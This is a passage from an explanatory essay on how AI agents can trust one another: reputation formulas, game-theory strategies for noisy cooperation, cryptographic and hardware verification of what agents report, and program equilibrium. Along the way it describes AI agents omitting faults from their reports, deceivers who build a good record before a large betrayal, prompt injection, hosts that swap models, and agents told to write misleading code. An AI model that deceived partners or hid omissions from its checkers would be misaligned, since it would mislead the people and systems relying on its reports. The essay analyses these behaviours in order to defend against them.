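However, discounting old outcomes limits how confident an agent can become, because the whole record can never weigh more than 1/(1 − r) new observations. At r = 0.9 that is ten, so the highest possible estimate is 11/12, or about 0.92, and no partner can reach 0.95. At r = 0.5 the highest estimate is 0.75, so an agent using this setting would always refuse the battery repair, even with a perfect partner.

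Nobody has a reliable way to choose the forgetting factor r. Jøsang and Ismail ran simulations with 0.9 and 0.7. ElSalamouny and colleagues discuss a proposal to set r at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the partner's behaviour stays the same, but the proposal includes no method for estimating m. ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer to model the change itself, treating the partner as moving between hidden states, each with its own success rate. One of their examples has a steady state that produces mostly successes, with a 1 percent chance of leaving it at each step, and a less stable state in which 95 percent of dealings fail. Such a partner has long good spells and shorter bad ones, so an observer should estimate which state it is in now. They use these models to measure the error that forgetting introduces, and find that it depends heavily on how stable the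 partner is.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

When an agent estimates its partner's reliability, it treats the partner's conduct as something to predict. In a continuing relationship, the partner also reacts to what the agent does, so an agent that responds badly to one failure may cause the next.

The simplest way to respond to a record is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it won Axelrod's computer tournaments. It never defects first, and it stops retaliating as soon as the other player cooperates. However, *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that mistakes can trap two tit-for-tat players in a deadlock. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A, copying B's earlier move, cooperates. A then copies B's defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting.

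With the payoffs above, each of them now averages 2.5 points a round, half of the 5 and the 0. Only another mistake can end the feud, and it is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both players defecting every round. From mutual defection, a further mistake starts the alternation again. Over a long game they spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection, so their average is

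½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The players would do just as well by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because it also lengthens the wait for the mistake that would end a feud. The players would probably escape the damage only in a short relationship.

### Forgiving without inviting exploitation

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too high, the other player can profit by defecting.

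Consider a player who defects once against this strategy and then returns to cooperation. It gains 2 points in the round when it defects. In the next round its partner cooperates with probability q instead of for certain, so its expected score is 3q instead of 3. In a game long enough for later points to count in full, the defection does not pay as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, which means q ≤ 1/3

A player who defects in every round averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which exceeds 3 only if q is above one half. The stricter limit of one third therefore applies. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the same rate for these payoffs in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. With q at one third, a feud ends after two retaliations on average.

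Contrite tit-for-tat involves no randomness. It tracks each player's standing, which is good unless the player has defected without provocation. A player in bad standing accepts one retaliation, and the retaliator stays in good standing. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, doesn't track standing. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The table shows how pairs of players with the same strategy recover after A defects by mistake in round 1. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's move first.

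| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Which of these strategies an agent should use depends on its partner. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generous tit-for-tat does very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even more effectively among players who have. Boerlijst and colleagues add that contrite tit-for-tat can establish itself in a population of defectors, where generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov both do badly. Pavlov, for instance, cooperates with a constant defector every second round. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports simulations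 of evolving populations in which selection favoured a broad class of generous strategies, which sometimes outperformed Pavlov too. Strategies designed to extort a larger share from the other player did not last.

Contrition works when a player knows that it has defected, but it fails when the players disagree about what happened. If B wrongly believes that A is in bad standing, B defects and considers itself justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two start retaliating against each other again. The station's agents could have the same disagreement. The power agent was following an instruction, so it would not count its omission as a defection. If the life-support agent retaliated by withholding its charging schedule, the power agent would take this as the first offence.

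The one-third limit on forgiveness doesn't apply to the station, because it comes from the 2 points a defector gains. In the battery repair, an agent gains nothing by letting down a partner that relies on it, so even constant forgiveness would give it no reason to fail. It might still fail for other reasons, and its partner would then lose 30 points, so the amount of forgiveness should depend on how likely another failure is.

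### How people respond to noisy conduct

Fudenberg and colleagues tested these ideas with 384 volunteers at Harvard. Pairs of strangers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. In the main experiments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

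When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 percent of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time. People were more patient when errors were possible. In the groups with the largest benefit, players overlooked a partner's first defection 42 percent of the time with no errors, 77 percent with an error rate of 1/16, and 66 percent with a rate of 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

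Patient play also scored well. With the largest benefit and the higher error rate, the best strategy in common use was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Against the mix of players in the experiment, its expected score was 29.7 points per partner, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection. The researchers found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, which would have scored only 25.4. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the study in 2016.

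The results do not show that leniency is safe against everyone. In the three groups where cooperation was an equilibrium, a player who defected in the first round and then played a lenient strategy would have earned 0.2 to 5.3 percent more than with any of the strategies in use. No player seems to have discovered this, perhaps because the games were too complicated to learn in 90 minutes. An AI agent with more practice might. How current models respond to a partner's record is a separate empirical question.

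Between 14 and 23 percent of players in those three groups defected constantly, although it earned them less. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that many of them almost never tried cooperating and so never learned that it would have earned them more. A station agent that always hedges likewise never learns whether its partner would have done its part, so it needs to take some risks to create a record it can judge by.

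### When an update changes the partner

Suppose the power agent has reported 37 faults and missed one, so its estimate for fault reports is 0.95. Engineers then replace its model. The new system has the same name and controls, but most of its record comes from its predecessor. If the life-support agent keeps the whole count, three missed faults in a row will lower the estimate only to 0.88.

A supporter of the record can reply that a known update is a reason to give old evidence less weight, not to abandon the method. If the life-support agent keeps one tenth of each count, the estimate starts at 0.81, and the same three failures lower it to 0.53. The right fraction depends on how much of the partner's work the update affects. An update can also make a bad record out of date. Once the operators withdraw the instruction to keep unconfirmed faults private, the power agent's earlier omissions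 are a poor guide to what it will report next.

Discounting would benefit a system with a bad record by giving it a fresh start. Jøsang and Ismail describe sellers who shed a bad reputation by changing their names. An operator could do the same for its system by announcing a trivial update. The life-support agent can guard against this by keeping the old failures in its count until the operators explain what they have fixed.

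The reply is much weaker when nobody announces the update. Forgetting eventually corrects the estimate, but only after the changed system has failed several times, and each failure may do serious harm. To learn of the change before any failure, the life-support agent would need evidence of which program its partner is running, which the partner's past conduct cannot provide.

### Small tasks and large betrayals

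A partner's good conduct on routine tasks may be a poor guide to how it will act in a rare emergency, and there are too few emergencies to build a separate record. By the beta formula, reaching an estimate of 0.999 for handling fires would take 998 successes without a failure, which is more fires than any station will have.

Jøsang and Ismail give a dealing more weight when more is at stake. If a routine report counts as a tenth of a success, an agent needs 180 of them to reach an estimate of 0.95 instead of 18. This keeps trivial successes from outweighing serious failures. Drills can add evidence from conditions closer to an emergency. But weighting cannot supply missing evidence, and an agent that counts honestly will have an estimate not far above 0.5 for anything its partner has never done.

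A deceiver can deliberately build a good record on small tasks and then exploit it on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. The beta formula doesn't protect against this because it treats failures as random, while a deceiver chooses to fail when it is most profitable.

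The best reply is to limit what any one betrayal can gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 95 percent chance of another round, a player can expect 19 more rounds, each worth 2 points more with cooperation than without it. Ending that cooperation would lose the player 38 points, so a betrayal that gains less isn't worthwhile. Replacing the battery modules one at a time keeps the possible gain small. A deceiver would then have to do useful work almost all the time, and its partner would benefit from that work.

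This protection depends on the deceiver having something to lose in later dealings. It disappears on the last day of the mission, or if the partner's real aim is to destroy the station. It may also be weak for an agent that its operators plan to replace next month. Attaching the record to the operators as well would help, since they will probably want others to work with their next agent.

### Two observers, two scores

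Two agents can follow the same formula and still disagree about a partner. Suppose a third agent at the station, the repair agent, has received 56 good reports and two bad ones from the power agent, so its estimate is 0.95. The life-support agent has received three good reports and two bad ones, so its estimate is 0.57. The repair agent would go ahead with a joint task that the life-support agent would refuse, and each might think the other unreasonable.

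Jøsang and Ismail accept this consequence. In their model a partner's reputation is always relative to an observer, and they deny that the partner also has an objective one. The two observers can combine their evidence by adding their counts, which here gives 59 successes and four failures, an estimate of 0.92. They must not count the same event twice, and each has to decide how far to believe the other's counts, a problem that grows when many agents share reputations.

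Exchanging descriptions of events works better than exchanging totals, because the observers may disagree about what counts as a failure. The repair agent might have classed a withheld report as correct behaviour under the power agent's instructions. The observers may also rely on different kinds of report. If the repair agent mostly receives confirmed faults and the life-support agent mostly needs early warnings, the combined estimate of 0.92 would mislead the life-support agent, and its own estimate of 0.57 would be the better guide.

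Both counts also leave out anything neither observer has noticed. Until the life-support agent found the battery fault in the maintenance log, it recorded each daily summary that omitted the fault as a success.

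## The case for verifying what a partner says and does

An agent can avoid many of the problems with records by checking a partner's claims directly. Checking works from the start of a mission, before any record exists, and it catches honest mistakes as well as lies. Two observers who check the same evidence should reach the same verdict, even if they have had different dealings with the partner.

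Supporters of this view conclude that agents can cooperate before they trust each other when checking takes little effort. In the battery repair, each agent had to commit before seeing what the other had done. Suppose instead that the power agent disconnects the bank first, and the life-support agent slows its scrubbers once its own meter shows that the bank is off. The life-support agent no longer risks acting alone. The power agent still does, but it only has to believe that its partner is willing, because a willing partner that can see the bank is off has no reason to hesitate. If the power agent puts the probability that its partner is willing at 0.9, relying has an expected score of 6, compared with 2 for hedging. In the original version, doubt about the partner's confidence made hedging the better choice.

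### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a report is wrong with probability p, that acting on a wrong report loses L, and that a check costs c and always reveals an error in time. Skipping the check loses p × L on average, and making it costs c. The agent should therefore check when

p × L > c

If an undetected error loses 100 units and a check uses 1, the agent should check when its partner's error rate is above 1 percent. At 2 percent, skipping the check loses 2 units on average. At 0.5 percent, skipping it loses only 0.5, so checking uses more than it saves.

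A check that catches only half of all errors prevents only half the loss, which raises the threshold to 2 percent. Checking also causes delay, and an agent that keeps checking may never act.

The agent can estimate a partner's error rate from its record. By the beta formula, a new partner's estimated error rate falls to 1 percent after 98 correct reports and no wrong ones. The agent should check every report until then, but the two can work together from the start. If a check took 0.01 units of effort instead of 1, checking would remain worthwhile for 9,998 correct reports, so an agent that can check very easily hardly needs a record of its partner.

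The rule treats errors as accidents. A partner that wanted to mislead the agent would lie in reports it expected to go unchecked, so the agent should also check some reports at random. Suppose that an undetected lie gains the partner 2 points and a detected one loses it 38 points of future cooperation, as in the earlier example of a betrayal. If the agent checks a fraction q of reports, a lie gains the partner 2(1 − q) − 38q points on average, which is negative when q exceeds 5 percent. Random checks above that rate deter only a partner that values future cooperation.

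### Who sent the message

Software can check who sent a message, which model and version produced it, whether the actions it reports took place, and whether the results are correct. Each check addresses a question that the previous one leaves open.

A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a number from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. Public registries, some of them on blockchains, can link keys to agents.

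A valid signature does not show that a message is true. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that the sender is the party in doubt, and that a lying agent with its own key can sign its lie. An agent may also make false claims without intending to deceive. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, and an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads (prompt injection). In Ghosh's model, a receiver that checks signatures on web requests and rejects most repeated messages accepted 682 of 712 false messages.

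A signature also does not show that the agent wrote the text. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the host, the company or person that controls the machine an agent runs on. A host can replace the model, edit its output or write the messages itself. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

### Which model and version ran

Proof of which program ran would expose an unannounced update or a host that substitutes a different model. There are three main ways to get this proof.

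One verification method uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. When a program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. After the program runs, the hardware signs a statement containing this fingerprint and a second one that covers the input and output. The receiver checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the published program and the message it received. Jin and colleagues altered the program in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in 100, and the checks detected every alteration.

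Running inside the protected area made their system 34 percent slower on average. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary server able to run the agent, mainly because the protected area needs enough memory for the entire software environment. According to Grigor and colleagues, the latest protected graphics processors can run state-of-the-art models in this way. But Jin and colleagues sent their model calls to an outside provider, so their attestation covered only the program around the model. The receiver must also trust the hardware manufacturer, and attackers have extracted secret keys from some of these processors.

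A succinct cryptographic proof lets one party check another's computation with far less work than repeating it, and without special hardware. The party that ran the program expresses the computation as a large system of equations and produces a short proof that its result satisfies them. A proof that reveals nothing else is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Such proofs are already fast for simple statements. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured a proof that a hidden number does not exceed a limit. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to verify, and was 608 bytes long. The power agent could similarly prove that its battery reserve is above 40 percent without revealing the level. Someone else must set the limit, or a compromised agent could choose one so loose that any value passes.

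Proving a large model's output still takes too much computation to be practical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) reports that working systems now produce proofs for language models, but judges these systems too immature to replace ordinary high-volume services. Most of these systems also round the model's numbers to make the proof manageable, so the proven answer can differ from the one the model would normally give.

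Other agents can also check a partner's output by repeating the computation. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, note that a model given the same text, settings and random seed on identical hardware produces the same output. A checker can therefore supply the prompt and the beginning of an answer and see whether the model continues with the same words. In their test, regenerating the last 50 tokens (word fragments) of a 792-token answer was 12.4 times faster than regenerating all of it.

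Several checkers can share the work by testing random segments. If an answer has 20 segments and someone has altered two, a checker that tests one segment misses the change with probability 18/20. The probability that at least one of several independent checkers notices is

1 − (18/20)^(number of checkers)

The chance of detection is about 40 percent with five checkers and 65 percent with ten. If each of the ten tests two segments, it rises to 88 percent. But together they then regenerate as much text as the whole answer contains, and a single checker that regenerated the whole answer would miss nothing. Sampling saves more work when a host replaces the entire answer with one from a cheaper model, because testing a single segment would probably reveal the switch.

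The method fails even between honest partners when their hardware differs. When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on one model of graphics processor and checked it on another, tiny rounding differences made verification fail. Allen and colleagues describe a system, TAO, that accepts differences within measured limits. They also describe ways to repeat a computation only when someone disputes the result. The two sides compare their records of the computation at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the disagreement, and so on until they have narrowed it to one step. An arbiter runs only that step. For a computation of a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds.

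Grigor and colleagues give rough costs for these methods, relative to running the same program without proof:

| Method | Cost | What the receiver must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | 1 to 1.3 times | The hardware's maker and design |
| Succinct proof | 100 to 10,000 times | The cryptography |
| Re-execution by a group | One full run per member | An honest majority |
| Notarised web transcript | 2 to 5 times | The notary and the remote server |

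The notarised transcript is for agents that rent their model from another company. An independent notary joins the encrypted connection without being able to read it, then signs a commitment to the data exchanged. The agent can later show that an answer came from that company's server while keeping its passwords hidden. The transcript does not show which model the company ran.

Allen and colleagues describe an experimental test that can expose a substituted model. The company commits in advance to its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and then to the internal values behind each answer. A checker traces a random path through those values and confirms that they follow from the weights. This takes milliseconds, but researchers have not yet made it secure against a company that fabricates all the values.

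Grigor and colleagues combine such methods in an identity document that lists an agent's model and tools and how to verify each. A hash of the document serves as the agent's ID. If the power agent's document named an exact model version, updating the model would change the ID, giving the life-support agent reason to discount the old record.

### Whether the action took place

An agent can run the program it claims to run and still report an action that never happened. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages protocol, published in October 2026, attaches evidence to each claim. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and records each agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot write to. The log combines the hashes of its entries, pair by pair, into a single hash, which changes if anyone alters an entry. Showing that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about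 20 hashes.

In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81:

1. Agent A first asks for authority to request refunds of up to $200 on that order. The signer puts the exact terms to Alice, a person with the power to approve them, and she agrees. The signer records A's request, the question to Alice and her answer, and gives A a permit that lasts an hour.
2. A writes its message to B. It attaches the permit, the three records and the hashes that show they are in the log.
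3. The signer confirms that A is the sender, adds the time and a number that no other message will use, and signs the message.
4. B's software checks the signature and confirms that the message is new and meant for B. It then checks that the records are in the log, that Alice's answer belongs to this request, and that the refund is within the terms she approved. It accepts the message.

If A also claims that the refund software passed its tests without attaching evidence, B's software marks the claim as unproven, and B should treat it as only A's word. A tool result counts as proof only if a separate service ran the tool and reported the outcome. A result that A reports itself stays unproven, no matter how many records A attaches. If A asks for $500, B's software rejects the message.

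Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false, built from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. B's software rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver that checked nothing accepted all 712, and models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Verification took about a millisecond, but the sender also had to wait about a second for the log to cover its latest records.

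The protocol missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. One was to accept no false messages. The other was to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had proper evidence, but it proved 76 of 78. For the other two claims, an agent had reached a website that returned "page not found", and the log recorded this as an unsuccessful request.

These results probably overstate how well the protocol works. Ghosh designed both it and the list of lies, and built the rival protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. An earlier version had accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including a request for $50 backed by Alice's approval of $5. Ghosh fixed such faults and tested again on largely the same messages. The guarantees also depend on an honest signer, since anyone who stole its key could forge messages, permits and records. Still, the protocol does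 much better than signatures alone because B can compare each claim with a record that A did not write.

### Whether the result is correct

All ten false messages that the protocol accepted contained real evidence that was out of date. In five, the sender cited tests that a program had passed before someone changed it, although the changed program had failed them. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten. At the station, the power agent could likewise prove that battery bank two passed a test at nine o'clock, although the bank failed at ten. The life-support agent can limit this risk by refusing evidence older than a few minutes or by taking its own reading.

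A valid proof can also rest on false data. If a faulty sensor puts the battery reserve at 80 percent when it is really 30, the power agent can correctly prove that its recorded figure is above 40. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and proposes tying the proof to an attestation that a particular program read the value from its source, but tested this only with a simulated attestation authority. Even a perfect version would show only where the number came from. Allen and colleagues note that software can likewise prove that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. In the battery example, a second sensor would help the life-support agent more than a better proof would.

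Attestation has a further limit when nobody understands the program it identifies. A fingerprint of a model's weights can show that they haven't changed since yesterday, but not what the model will do in a new situation. The station's agents already know that they run copies of one model, but the life-support agent didn't have its partner's instruction about unconfirmed faults. Some attestation systems deliberately hide such instructions. Jin and colleagues, for example, treat the developer's prompts as trade secrets and leave them out of the fingerprint.

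Jin and colleagues' own system proves that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's responses for harmful or false content, ran before a response went out, but not that the guardrail worked. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81 percent of false statements but also rejected 39 percent of true ones. Receivers must be able to inspect the guardrail's code, so a dishonest developer can inspect it too and search for responses that get past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system's proof as evidence of safety.

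When the receiver can check a result itself, it matters much less how the partner produced it. If the power agent proposes a schedule for the week, the life-support agent can add up the loads and confirm that they never exceed the supply, even if finding the schedule took hours. Many important claims can't be checked this way. If the power agent forecasts that a weak battery will last another month, the life-support agent has to rely on its partner's record or plan for the forecast to be wrong.

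### What the power agent left out

None of these checks would have exposed the withheld fault report. The power agent's signature on the daily summary would have been valid, its model would have matched its attestation, the tests it listed would have taken place, and every figure could have been correct. Ghosh states that the protocol cannot prove absence, because the sender chooses which records to attach. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that a host can run an agent several times and pass on only the answer it likes, with a valid proof.

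To detect an omission, the life-support agent needs evidence of everything the power agent could have reported. A shared log can supply this if the fault detector writes to it directly, so that the power agent cannot decide what goes in. Each entry should carry a number and the hash of the entry before it. If the fault is entry 412 and the power agent hands over only entries 400 to 411 and 413 to 420, the life-support agent can see that a number is missing and that the hash in entry 413 matches none of the entries it received.

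A partner could still hide recent entries by stopping early, for instance at entry 411. Ghosh has designed an extension to prevent this, in which the signer adds the number and hash of the sender's latest entry to every message. The sender must then supply every entry from the event it cites up to that latest one, and each entry adds about 1 kilobyte. Ghosh has not yet tested the extension, and it covers only one session of one agent, so it would miss a fault that the power agent recorded in another session. The log's operator could also show different versions to different readers. Independent witnesses can guard against this by signing the log's latest hash only if it is consistent with every version they have seen before.

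Such a log can hide the details of an action. Ghosh's protocol can do this with a commitment, a coded value that the sender can later open but cannot change. The power agent could use one to keep the details of an unconfirmed fault private, as its operators wanted, while letting the life-support agent see that a fault entry existed. The life-support agent could then add a safety margin to its scrubber schedule or ask the operators for the details. Showing that the entry existed would still reveal more than the operators' instruction allowed, so they would have to agree to it first.

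A log also leaves out any inference that an agent doesn't record. If the power agent inferred the fault by comparing several normal-looking readings, the detector would have had no fault to record. The log would contain the readings, but the life-support agent would have to make the same inference to find the fault.

Finally, someone has to read the log. The station's maintenance log already contained the fault, but the life-support agent found the entry only days later. A simple program that compared each daily summary with the fault entries could have found the omission on the day the entry appeared, with almost no effort.

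## The case for verifying what a partner is

An agent that checks a report learns about one claim, and only after its partner has made it. Some researchers hope that two AI systems could each learn what the other will do before it acts, by opening their code, weights or reasoning to each other. People have to infer each other's intentions from behaviour, but an AI system consists of files that another system could in principle copy, read and run.

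Inspection of this kind would fill several gaps in the records. An agent could find out how its partner would handle a fire before one happened. It could notice an unannounced update before it caused a failure, and it might recognise a deceptive partner that had so far behaved well. At the station, anyone who read the power agent's instruction about unconfirmed faults could have predicted that it would leave such a fault out of its summary.

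### Programs that read each other

The theory begins with program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player in a game submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could score more by changing only its own program.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), each player scores 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and score at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even between players who have no history and will never meet again. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium,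 so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but not certain.

The solution is fragile because the program compares text and ignores behaviour. If one copy has an extra space, neither program recognises the other and both defect, although they would otherwise act identically. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs also defect if one is in C++ and the other in Python. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) liken a population of these programs to incompatible cliques at war with each other. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would first have to work out which programs belong on it.

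### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use proof search instead of text comparison. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No defector can exploit FairBot as long as the formal system it uses proves only true statements.

Each of two FairBots cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which one occurs. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove that a proof of a statement would guarantee its truth only if it can already prove the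 statement.

The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.
2. From FairBot 2's code, if A has a proof, then B is true. From FairBot 1's code, if B has a proof, then A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part. Both programs would then find what they were looking for and cooperate. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
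4. The formal system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Since that proof exists, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The argument does not depend on how either program is written, so FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. A real program cannot search forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs that search only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough.

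The battery repair stopped because each station agent was unsure whether the other had doubts, and proof would remove that uncertainty. If each agent relied on its partner only if it found a proof that the partner would rely on it, both would find one and the repair would go ahead. A rule that sounds more trusting is to rely unless the agent can prove that its partner would hedge, but if both agents followed it, both would hedge, by the same argument with the two actions swapped. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use this symmetry to show that when the two rules meet in a prisoner's dilemma, the program with the more trusting rule cooperates and the other defects.

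FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though Barasz and colleagues note that it would score more points by defecting. Their PrudentBot does defect against such a program, because it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The station's agents don't need this refinement, because neither gains by letting down a partner that relies on it.

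### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also predict its partner by running it. But if each program starts by simulating the other, each simulation has to start another, and neither program ever decides.

Oesterheld's program escapes the regress by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the partner's program with itself as the opponent and copies whatever the partner does. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations, and each program in the chain has a probability ε of ending it. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred contains more than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

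The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. At ε = 0.05, the defector scores 5 points in one game out of 20 and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.2. It would have scored 3 by cooperating. In effect, the program plays generous tit-for-tat against a simulated partner, and the same limit applies to ε. With these payoffs, a partner can gain by sometimes defecting only if ε is above one third.

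Simulation works on programs that nobody can analyse. It is also compatible with proof, since *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and a FairBot cooperate with each other. With three players, however, the number of simulations grows exponentially because each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the tenth level alone would contain about 600. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) obtain much wider results when all the programs share a source of random numbers. They also prove that without this shared source, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

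### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know how alike they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) models a game in which each player's policy receives only a possibly noisy number measuring how much the two policies differ. A policy that cooperates when the number is small and defects when it is large can sustain cooperation, because a player who switched to a defecting policy would increase the difference and lead the other player to defect.

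There is also a more controversial argument, which needs no such policy. Suppose two players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability b, defecting has an expected score of

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

Defecting is expected to score no more than the 3 points from cooperating when b is at least one half. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice does not affect the other player, so defecting still scores more whatever the other does. The dispute matters less at the station, where each agent does best by matching its partner, so similarity only has to help it predict what the partner will do.

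In the preprint *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use such information. They gave nine models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent, in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at a score of 0 to always cooperating at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. In a stag hunt, the game closest to the station's, the score mattered mainly when it was low.

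The models' choices depended little on where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five models that it was based on one of ten tests, including seven existing benchmarks, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and personality, and two sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100.

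In a further experiment, the researchers computed real similarity scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. They either counted how often the two models' answers agreed or asked each model to judge the other's answers and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers agreed so rarely that almost all of the models defected when they saw the score. When they judged the similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and mostly cooperated. This benefited them because their partners had overestimated the similarity too. The same mistake would have hurt them against a partner that planned to defect.

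### Language models as readers of strategies

Language models can also read a partner's program and predict what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the original names with uninformative-looking ones, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name. Strategies that used random choices were harder to predict. Newer models probably do better, but the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader.

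In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds and could see the opponent's previous program each time. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group regularly wrote code that seemed mainly meant to mislead its reader, and it didn't score much more than its opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon abandoned programs that parsed the opponent's code and settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. Partners who meet often may be able to rely mostly on each other's record instead of inspection.

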